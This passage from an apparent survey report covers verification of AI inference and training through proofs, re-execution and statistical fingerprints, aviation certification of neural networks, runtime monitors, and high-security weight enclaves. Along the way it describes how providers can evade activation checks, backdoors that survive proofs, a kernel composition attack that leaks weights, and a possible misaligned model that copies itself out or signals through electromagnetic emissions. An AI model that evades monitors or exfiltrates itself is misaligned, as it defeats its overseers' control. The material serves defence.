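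NanoZK has not reached that scale. Its block passes 128 numbers per token from layer to layer, whereas the smallest GPT-2 passes 768. Wang projects that proving all 12 layers of that GPT-2 would take about two minutes with 12 GPUs, but zkLLM reportedly takes 15.8 seconds for a model of that size. NanoZK's advantages are its precise lookup tables and its small proofs, which auditors can check one layer at a time.

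Older estimates can overstate how long these methods take. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That figure comes from counting 803 seconds for every token, but Solberg counts the 803 seconds as covering 2,048 tokens. A prover can process a finished answer in a single pass, so about a quarter of an hour is more realistic.

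Generating a proof still takes far more GPU time than ordinary inference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times against its own inference server but about 90 times against a faster commercial-style setup, so the headline figures overstate the difference between the two systems. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Checking a proof takes about 20 seconds on one CPU core with either system.

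Each system also restricts what a provider can serve. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not cover random sampling, the usual way of choosing tokens. Sable covers sampling and the rule for ending an answer, and can handle 16,384 tokens. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. Sable therefore suits open models, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

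The provider must also run the whole-number version of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from the ordinary floating-point model matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. A customer who approved the original model would have to test the converted one separately. Solberg found that conversion changed two Qwen3 models' scores on MMLU and a mathematics test by less than two percentage points, which many users would accept.

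FlashProve includes a Lean proof that its protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. Customers would normally run a fast C++ verifier, which has no such proof but agreed with a slower Lean verifier on every test. FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code all match, so a person still has to compare them.

A much faster method gives up some of this certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along one sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama 2 7B. The method assumes that a different computation would produce noticeably different values, an assumption the researchers support with experiments. Its proofs must also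 include some of the weights.

### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training could show that a developer used the declared data and procedure, and stayed under a limit on computing power. Developers currently report these things themselves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving the operations it covers took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, and committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. A frontier training run has millions of steps, so proving all of them this way is unrealistic.

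*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the training operations. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design before training. During training, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, while devices on the network hash the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step. The developer loads the stored weights for that step, reruns it, and proves that sampled operations match the published hashes. Unlike the inference systems above, this system would check the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually performed.

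Only parts of a system for checking results without trusting the machine exist. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training repeatable bit for bit slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. A basic GPU kernel for hashing added 1.6% to 3.3%. They estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% for a 405-billion-parameter model, assuming a better hashing kernel and excluding the overhead of the proofs. They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months.

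The title's claim that this "is possible" is therefore an engineering judgement that has not been tested at scale. The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One common way of splitting a model across GPUs is especially difficult to support because the existing settings for repeatable results reduce bandwidth between the GPUs by 64% to 89%. The proposed remedy is a custom GPU kernel that nobody has built yet.

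### Why two honest machines can disagree

In re-execution, the verifier runs the same model on the same prompt and compares the answers, which requires no new cryptography. But even machines that run the model correctly can give different answers, because of the same rounding that can undermine a proof about a network. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

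The order in which an inference server adds numbers can depend on how many people are using it. The server processes requests in batches, and GPU libraries split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at quiet and busy times. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers.

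Thinking Machines also showed how to remove most of this variation with GPU kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the model, the software and the type of GPU stay the same, the verifier can then require an exact match. Whole-number models avoid the problem entirely because whole numbers have the same total in any order. Sable's inference server generates tokens as fast as a standard 8-bit server for one user and at 79% of the standard server's speed for 32 users at once, but it processes their prompts 2.7 times more slowly.

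### Checks that tolerate small differences

Many providers use different GPUs and software from their customers, so customers can't expect an exact match. Statistical checks instead test whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints, which is faster than generating the text. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

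Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold failed to detect small changes such as quantization. But a classifier they trained on the same kind of fingerprint detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within a few tokens. The fingerprints evidently contain the necessary information, but the threshold has to suit the model.

They also developed two checks of their own. Token-DiFR uses the answer itself and requires no extra work from the provider. Inference servers commonly pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest, and a shared seed lets the verifier reproduce that noise. Suppose the verifier's scores, with noise added, are 9.31 for "Paris" and 9.29 for "the", but the provider sent "the". Rounding could explain this gap of 0.02, but it would be unlikely to explain a gap of 3. The check averages these gaps over many tokens. With the shared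 seed, more than 98% of tokens normally match exactly, so a dishonest provider has little freedom to send different ones.

Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, but needs 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. The table shows roughly how many tokens each check needed to detect a change reliably, with false alarms limited to 1%.

| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
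|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| Stored context kept in 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4, or up to 20 on a noisier model |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect |
| Sampling slightly more random than agreed | A few thousand, but unreliable on one model with mixed GPUs | Cannot detect |

Activation checks cannot detect the last two changes because they test only whether the model would produce those activations when given that text. A provider could write any answer, run it through the right model and send a fingerprint that passes the check. The checks still deter a provider that wants to save money, since it has to run the expensive model anyway, but they do not stop one that wants to alter the answer.

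Which differences count as honest is partly a choice. On one Qwen3 model, switching from vLLM to another popular inference program caused gaps as large as those from storing the context in 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main comparison. A customer who accepts its differences as honest would also have to accept some cheating that causes gaps of about the same size.

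### Can an operator afford to make everything repeatable?

Exact re-execution can be hard for an operator with thousands of GPUs. The framework, the libraries, the compiler and every custom GPU kernel must give repeatable results, and one that doesn't can spoil the comparison. Some of this code is closed, and any update may change the results. vLLM changes about 20 times a day, so the operator would have to either freeze the software and go without fixes, or keep testing whether its results are still repeatable.

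For some purposes, the verifier can avoid most of this overhead by checking random samples. It needs only a few reference machines with the software versions in use, because it can replay each sampled request on its own. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, exact checks of 500 random requests have a 99.3% chance of catching it. Sampling also makes proofs practical, since proving one request in 1,000 would add only about 5% to 9% to a provider's GPU time.

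The provider has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Wang similarly warns that if the verifier checks only some of a model's layers, a provider that knows which ones could tamper with the others.

Random sampling is little use against an attacker who needs to change only one important answer. If one answer in a million is false, 500 random checks have a 0.05% chance of including it. An operator worried about this attack should check every answer that could trigger a serious action, such as a change to a flight plan. Statistical checks are also weak here, because they need hundreds of tokens and a short answer may not contain that many. With a 1% false-alarm rate, they would also flag about ten of every 1,000 honest batches, so a cheating provider could blame a real detection on rounding, an excuse that is much harder to make when the check requires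 an exact match.

The objection is stronger for training. Each step depends on the weights from the step before, so the verifier needs a copy of those weights to replay it. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the weights from the last 100 steps alone would take up 81 terabytes. Rival states must also find out whether the other side has machines that nobody is checking.

### A correct answer from a harmful model

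Proofs of inference are most useful when someone has already examined the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods and is commercially useful because it lets an auditor confirm that a service still uses the model that outside evaluators tested.

But the model identified by a valid proof, like one identified by a genuine attestation, may have a backdoor, and Wang explicitly leaves poisoned training data out of scope. A proof also doesn't show what else the machine did, such as keeping a copy of the prompt. In the example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the bank could demand a valid proof for every loan decision and still approve the loans the attacker had arranged, because those decisions also came from the backdoored classifier it bought.

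## How do safety certifiers treat learned and unused functions?

Aviation certifiers expect developers to remove code that serves no purpose and to show that any other unused code cannot run by accident. They cannot apply this rule to a neural network, because its weights don't divide into functions that someone could remove or switch off. European regulators and an international committee are therefore drafting rules for assessing the data, the training and the finished network instead. The drafts were unfinished in late 2026, and so far they exclude learned components from the most critical functions. A developer can also limit the damage a network can do by having a simple, well-tested program take over when necessary.

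### Why every line needs a reason

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for software on aircraft. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. Developers write requirements for the software, break them down into more detailed ones, and write code to meet those. They also record which code and tests belong to each requirement, so a reviewer can start from any line of code and find out why it is there.

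Developers must write the tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure how much of the code the tests reached, which is called structural coverage. Code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for. How much coverage is needed depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
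| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every statement and decision, and each condition must affect a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Suppose a program sounds a horn if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. One test, with the aircraft low and the gear up, runs every statement. Level B also needs a test in which the horn stays silent. Level A needs three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that altitude and gear position can each change the result independently.

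If the tests miss some code, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten a test, or a requirement may be missing. If the code got there by mistake and can't run in any configuration of the aircraft, it is dead code, and they must remove it. Deactivated code is included on purpose and traces to a requirement, but it doesn't run on this aircraft, or runs only with certain options. It might be an unused library function, or support for a radar that only some customers buy. Developers can keep it if they show that it can't be switched on by accident. If it runs on other aircraft, they also have to test it as configured for those aircraft.

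Structural coverage resembles the profiles that debloating tools use, but it leads to a different decision. If the tests missed some error handling, a debloating tool would delete it, whereas developers following DO-178C would keep it and write another test.

An ordinary AI stack would be very hard to certify under these rules. When Zhang and Ali-Eldin profiled vLLM, 93% of the CPU functions in its libraries did not run. At Level C, an operator would have to remove or explain each of those functions, and also find requirements and tests for the remaining 7%. Writing a small program that runs only the one network would probably be easier.

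### One test can cover a whole network

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage of the code for a simple ReLU network. The same few lines compute every neuron, so one input runs every line. If some sums are positive and others negative, that input also produces both outcomes of the only interesting decision, whether to replace a sum with zero.

If someone replaced all of a network's weights with random numbers, code coverage would still be 100%. The test would probably fail because the answer would be wrong, so testing a network is still useful. But coverage doesn't show developers when their tests have missed something, because all of a network's behaviours take the same path through the code.

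Tracing fails for a similar reason. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting the new standard, explains that a machine produces a network's detailed design, and that this design cannot be traced directly to the function's purpose. A developer can trace the whole file of weights to the requirement "recommend an altitude", but can't say which requirement the 4,000th weight serves.

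An unwanted ability in a network's weights doesn't count as dead code, because the weights behind it take part in every calculation, or as deactivated code, because nobody specified it or built a switch for it. To rule out such an ability, a certifier has to rely on evidence about how the network behaves and how it was made.

### Requirements for data instead of lines

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which its 2024 concept paper defines as the planned, systematic work that gives enough confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The trained component must meet its requirements, cope with disturbances and perform well on data it has not seen. The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, uses the same idea.

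A small function made by Collins Aerospace is a convenient example. Recommended Cruise Level suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. A developer who followed the European approach for a function like this would have to do roughly the following:

1. Define where the function may operate, for example the range of aircraft weights, air temperatures and distances. EASA requires an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the component that contains the network.
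2. Set requirements for the data. They must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of that domain, and the data for the final test must be independent of the training data.
3. Train the network on the ground and freeze its weights. The records must show which data and which training run produced each version.
4. Test the frozen network on new data, including slightly disturbed inputs, and calculate a limit on how much worse it could do in service than in the tests.
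5. Convert the network for the aircraft's computer and show that this has not made its behaviour worse. The code that runs it still has to meet DO-178C.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, for the last step, checking the software and hardware separately cannot confirm that the converted network matches the trained one, so developers have to test them together. This would catch many of the rounding differences that can make a proof about an ideal network misleading, but only for the inputs they try.

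Keeping training separate from flight also reduces the amount of software that has to be certified, because PyTorch's 2.4 million lines of code can stay on the ground. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software. Developers who want to use its reliability as evidence must qualify it, which means showing that it is fit for that purpose.

The limit in step 4, called a generalisation bound, is hard to make tight enough. Suppose a network gives an unacceptable answer in 2% of 10,000 independent tests. A standard formula for the margin of error is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of tests and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer can be 99% confident that the true rate is below 3.5%. This holds only if conditions in service resemble the tests, so the operating domain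 and the data requirements matter as much as the formula.

The usual target for catastrophic failures on an airliner is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. For conventional software, certifiers instead rely on how developers wrote and checked it, but certifying a learned function depends much more on measured performance. EASA says it excludes the most critical uses because experience is limited and some methods for meeting its objectives do not exist yet.

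Even for less critical uses, developers are left to work out much of how to meet the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting objectives such as those for the operational design domain. Two companies could therefore present quite different evidence for the same claim.

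The FAA is instead concerned that the joint standard concentrates on how developers made a network and gives too little attention to the network that will fly. It wants evidence about the finished model, including its precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how much confidence its answers deserve. This is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished model are weak evidence that it has no backdoor, and the FAA still wants to know whether the data cover the whole input domain. An operator who downloads a model without its training records would struggle under either approach.

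The FAA also defines unintended behaviour narrowly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it means what a model does with inputs from outside its operating domain. A backdoor with a trigger inside that domain would then count as intended behaviour. The definition may suit a function trained by a trusted company, but it is a poor one for an operator worried about sabotage.

### What the rules allowed in late 2026

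EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have as well as by criticality. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. At Level 2, the system can also decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from DO-178C's lettered criticality levels, so a Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice could still be highly critical.

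| Document | Status | What it covers | Main exclusions or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Criticality A and B; unsupervised learning above D; reinforcement learning |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; not yet adopted | AI Levels 1 and 2, supervised and unsupervised learning | Reinforcement learning and generative models, left for later; learning during operation |
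| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; consultation closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 | A draft of guidance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning with frozen weights | Criticality A and B; security; human factors |

Supervised learning uses examples with correct answers, and reinforcement learning uses trial and error with rewards. EASA's proposal responds to the EU AI Act and sets out general requirements. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA also has to publish a second proposal, which will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026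 as the planned date for the second proposal.

The joint standard is also late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in one ballot in 2025 and was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so the first users may have to work without them.

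The committee's 2025 draft was also more permissive than EASA's 2024 guidance for air traffic control, allowing learned components at the second-highest software level on the ground, which EASA excluded. Unless one side changes its position, a supplier could follow the standard and still have its application refused in Europe.

A language model that acts as a co-pilot is outside the first issue of the standard, and the first European proposal does not cover generative models. The standard also leaves out security, so a developer could meet all its objectives without looking for a planted backdoor. The committee has started separate work on security.

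Approval for AI with more authority may take much longer. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is quoted in the same article as opposing giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations at its present stage of development.

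The FAA has begun with individual applications instead of general rules. Collins sent it a white paper describing the cruise-level function's network, operating domain, training data and test results. The two then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document called an issue paper. Although the network was a small part of a larger system, it received no easier treatment.

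Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify new learning algorithms. The case supports this for a simple adviser, but Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage. The case therefore does not show what should replace that coverage for a more critical network.

### A simple program that can take over

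Runtime assurance lets a neural network control something important while a simpler program monitors it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor confirms that the system is in a safe region. If the system is about to leave that region, a switch hands control to a simple backup. Engineers can then concentrate their strongest evidence on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

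The safe region must end early enough for the backup to act before the system reaches danger. For example, a drone flying at its top speed of 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it at 4 metres per second squared, needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 5 metres, the backup must take over when the sensor shows 65 metres to the nearest obstacle. The drone will then stop in time even if a backdoor has made the network steer straight at a wall, provided that the network cannot interfere with the sensor, the monitor, the switch or the brakes.

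The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft will soon have no room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn and was diving towards the ground. It has saved at least ten pilots.

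This is good evidence for the monitor and the backup, neither of which depends on who or what is flying. It is weaker evidence for learned controllers, which might get into dangerous situations more often than trained pilots do. Machine-learning systems have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that returns control to its safety pilots if it exceeds set limits. In 2023 they flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots did not have to switch them off. A few test flights can't show how often pilots would have to do so in regular service.

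Runtime assurance works only if the monitor can measure the danger in time and the backup has a safe action to take. The F-16 system has a terrain map and can climb. A drone can often stop and hover, but an airliner can't, and an airliner short of fuel may not be able to abandon a landing and try again. For a model that summarises maintenance logs, the backup could show the mechanic the original log. But no sensor can measure whether a summary has left out the entry that matters, so the monitor would have no signal to trigger the backup.

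A monitor for a network that interprets camera images needs some other way to know where the runway is. If that source is good enough, the aircraft may not need the network, but the monitor can be much less precise than the network. A satellite position accurate to several metres may be too crude to steer by on a wide runway, but it can show that the aircraft is about to leave the runway. On a narrow taxiway, a position with the same error might be useless.

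A monitor can also be too cautious. If the drone's backup took over at 200 metres, the drone would be very safe but unable to fly down most streets. The designers of the F-16 system had to keep it from interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose, because pilots might otherwise have switched it off.

Regulators do not yet give full credit for pairing a neural network with a runtime monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence. EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow a lower assurance level for parts inside an AI component, so a developer could not relax the network's requirements by adding a monitor to the same component.

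### What an update does to an approval

An approval covers a particular combination of software, weights and hardware. Under EASA's guidance, certification does not carry over automatically when the computer or software that runs a network changes. The developer must do an impact analysis to work out which evidence no longer holds. The consequences would depend on the change, probably as follows.

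| Change | Evidence likely to survive | Evidence to check or redo |
|---|---|---|
| New GPU driver | Data and training records | Timing, memory use, error handling, and tests on the aircraft's computer |
| New mathematics library | Data and training records | The same, plus whether different rounding changes the network's answers |
| New weights, same design | Requirements and most evidence about the code | Training records, performance, robustness, and the match between the trained and installed network |

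Replacing a model's weights can require developers to repeat most of the learning assurance work, even if no code changes. EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers have to train a new version on the ground, introduce it as a controlled and documented change, and then monitor its performance in service.

vLLM's daily changes would be impossible to follow on these terms. An operator would have to save up fixes until there were enough important ones to justify another round of approval, which would happen less often with a smaller stack.

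The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. For instance, it could use data from more hospitals to retrain a network that reads heart scans, as long as the new version passed the agreed tests. This process suits planned retraining better than urgent patches for unforeseen flaws.

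Runtime assurance can also reduce the work of certifying updates. If new weights can't affect the monitor, the switch or the backup, the evidence for those parts should still hold. The developers of the X-62A's AI systems changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would not be feasible for an airliner, but the X-62A was an experimental aircraft with safety pilots aboard. An airline would still have to show that each new version did not trigger the backup too often.

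## What do classified networks and high-security AI data centres require?

Before a system can run on a classified network, assessors must check its safeguards against a standard catalogue, and a named official must then accept the risk of running it. High-security AI data centres have no finished standard yet. Under the most detailed draft, model weights would stay in isolated areas that run only tested and signed software and can send data out only slowly. Vendors sell some of the necessary hardware and software, but a complete site is still only planned.

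### One official accepts the risk

US agencies approve a computer system through accreditation, which they now usually call authorisation. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), it works roughly as follows:

1. The agency rates the harm that would follow if the system leaked data, gave corrupted results or stopped working.
2. It chooses controls, which are individual safeguards, from a catalogue that NIST publishes as SP 800-53. Many controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how often to review a list.
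3. The system's owner puts the controls in place, and an assessor tests whether they work.
4. An authorising official reviews the security plan, the assessor's report and the list of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. According to The Art of Service's *RMF Authorize Step*, the official can authorise the system, with or without conditions, or refuse.
5. The agency keeps monitoring the system, because changes can undo the assessment.

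A separate committee sets the rules for national security systems, which include classified networks. NIST's guidelines do not automatically apply to these systems, but the committee draws on the same catalogue.

An official who authorises a system accepts its remaining risk, so a system can be approved with known flaws. For example, an official might approve an inference server with an unpatched vulnerability if attackers could reach it only from a few guarded rooms and the agency needed it urgently. "Accredited" therefore means an official judged the risk worth taking, and another official might have judged differently.

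### What an agency has to switch off

The control closest to minimisation is CM-7, "least functionality". Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-7 Least Functionality*, requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only mission-essential capabilities, and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services that the organisation specifies. The control applies even to systems with the lowest security rating. The accompanying guidance, quoted in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-7 Mappings*, suggests removing unused software, disabling unused ports, and giving each component a single function where feasible.

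Suppose an agency defines an inference server's mission as answering text questions from its analysts. It could close every port except the one that receives questions, remove the image decoder and the remote-login program, and put the document database on a different machine.

A stricter version, CM-7(5), requires machines to block any program that is not on an approved list, which the organisation reviews regularly. The list can also cover individual scripts, drivers and shared libraries, and can identify each entry by a hash or a digital signature.

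That detail matters for AI software because much of vLLM is written in Python, and a list that approves the Python interpreter without covering scripts would let an attacker run any Python script. Approving a whole library also approves functions that the server never calls, so an operator would still need debloating tools to remove them. CM-7(5) helps little with the weights, because an agency has no setting that switches off a model's unneeded abilities.

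### Commercial models on classified networks

Companies put commercial models on classified networks well before anyone could inspect the models' weights thoroughly. In May 2024, Microsoft made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud disconnected from the internet. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude models would run in a Palantir environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud systems holding information classified up to Secret.

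Outsiders learn from such announcements which environment has approval, but little about what assessors tested in the model itself. Agencies do not normally publish the authorisation documents for classified systems, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. The public therefore cannot tell whether an official who approved a model had strong evidence about hidden behaviour or accepted the risk of it.

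Isolation helps with the confinement problem because a model on a closed network has no direct way to send classified text back to its supplier. But isolation does not remove a backdoor already in the model's weights. A backdoored model could do harm without sending anything out, for example by giving bad advice when a trigger appears in a document.

### Five levels of attacker

Classified networks protect a government's secrets. Owners of the most capable AI models have a related problem, because a foreign government would want to steal the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US think tank RAND, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for AI developers. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop attackers as capable as nation states, and SL5 assumes that the site is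 one of their top priorities.

Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated in a May 2025 talk that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This informal estimate is now more than a year old. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists. The task force aims to make it possible for companies to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

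The task force published its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. A June update was still version 0.1. The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue but covers only those that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and can use access their state has built up over decades. They might steal the weights or the research behind them, poison the training data, or collect the model's outputs to train a copy. The draft also treats a misaligned model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

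### Inside a weight enclave

The draft puts the whole development network behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs access to their weights, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

An enclave contains as little software as possible, and CM-7(5) applies to all of it. Developers write and test code elsewhere, and have it signed before sending it in. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside, so a researcher could not open a notebook next to the model, inspect activations and try another line of code. Interpretability researchers would probably be affected most, because they often work this way and need the weights.

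The signing requirement also covers what the draft calls operator binaries, the compiled programs that carry out individual mathematical operations on the accelerator, such as GPU kernels. A server that normally compiles some kernels at runtime would have to compile them in advance, and each change would need a new signature.

Signatures don't help if the model has already learned something harmful. The draft therefore requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and requires humans to review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so the enclave is much better at stopping theft than at stopping poisoned data.

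### When every step is permitted

Checking each GPU kernel separately does not prevent a composition attack, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to leak data. Suppose an accelerator accepts two signed GPU kernels. COPY copies a block of memory from an address the host computer chooses into an output buffer, and SEND passes that buffer to the host. Normally, COPY moves a finished answer and SEND delivers it. An attacker who controls the host gives COPY the address of the model's weights instead. Both kernels are genuine and run in their usual order, but the host receives part of the model, and the attacker can repeat the process until they have all of it.

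Shi and colleagues demonstrated this danger with an attack on vLLM that also used genuine GPU kernels with a wrong memory location. The attack gave one user an answer meant for another.

The first of two defences that Thiergart and colleagues suggest is accelerator firmware that runs operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, demonstrated a version of this and also had the accelerator control memory protection itself, so the host's processor is no longer part of the trusted computing base. In the COPY and SEND example, the firmware would have to check the addresses as well as the order of operations.

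The second defence is to fuse many operations into one larger GPU kernel, so that the host has fewer pieces to rearrange. Developers would then verify that the fused GPU kernels cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A company could do this without waiting for the chip maker, but it would have to do more of the work itself. The proofs by Koska and colleagues were long even for small GPU kernels, and one for a whole model layer would be much larger. The draft lists the feasibility of both defences as an open question.

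### A slow exit

The draft's most distinctive protection is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each weight enclave. It is designed on the assumption that other defences will fail. The limit does not depend on the servers' software, so an attacker who controls every computer in the enclave still can't send data out any faster.

A model with 500 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. At one megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second, copying it out takes

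10^12 / 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Text needs far less bandwidth. If a token is about four bytes, the same connection can carry 250,000 tokens a second. The limit could be much lower and still support many users. A lower limit would help because an attacker could first compress the weights to 4 bits each.

| Outbound limit | Text it can carry | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time after compression to 4 bits |
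|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 250,000 tokens per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 25,000 tokens per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 2,500 tokens per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

These times assume that the attacker can use the whole connection. In practice, the attacker would have to either hide the weights among real answers, which takes longer, or crowd out those answers, which users would notice. A limit gives defenders time, so it is most useful when somebody is also watching the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a specific limit, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long an attacker might go unnoticed.

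Several methods have been proposed to reduce the bandwidth an enclave needs. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning before releasing an answer, or combine the results of many runs. A powerful model inside the enclave could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside would then run.

The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It cannot protect an algorithmic secret, which may be just a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out in her talk. At 10 kilobytes per second, those lines could be sent out almost instantly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends limiting where complete insights are kept and who can see them, which relies more on people than on hardware.

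To deny an attacker any faster way to get data out, the draft also bans wireless devices, requires at least two authorised people to be present, and puts enclave machines in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the racks is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

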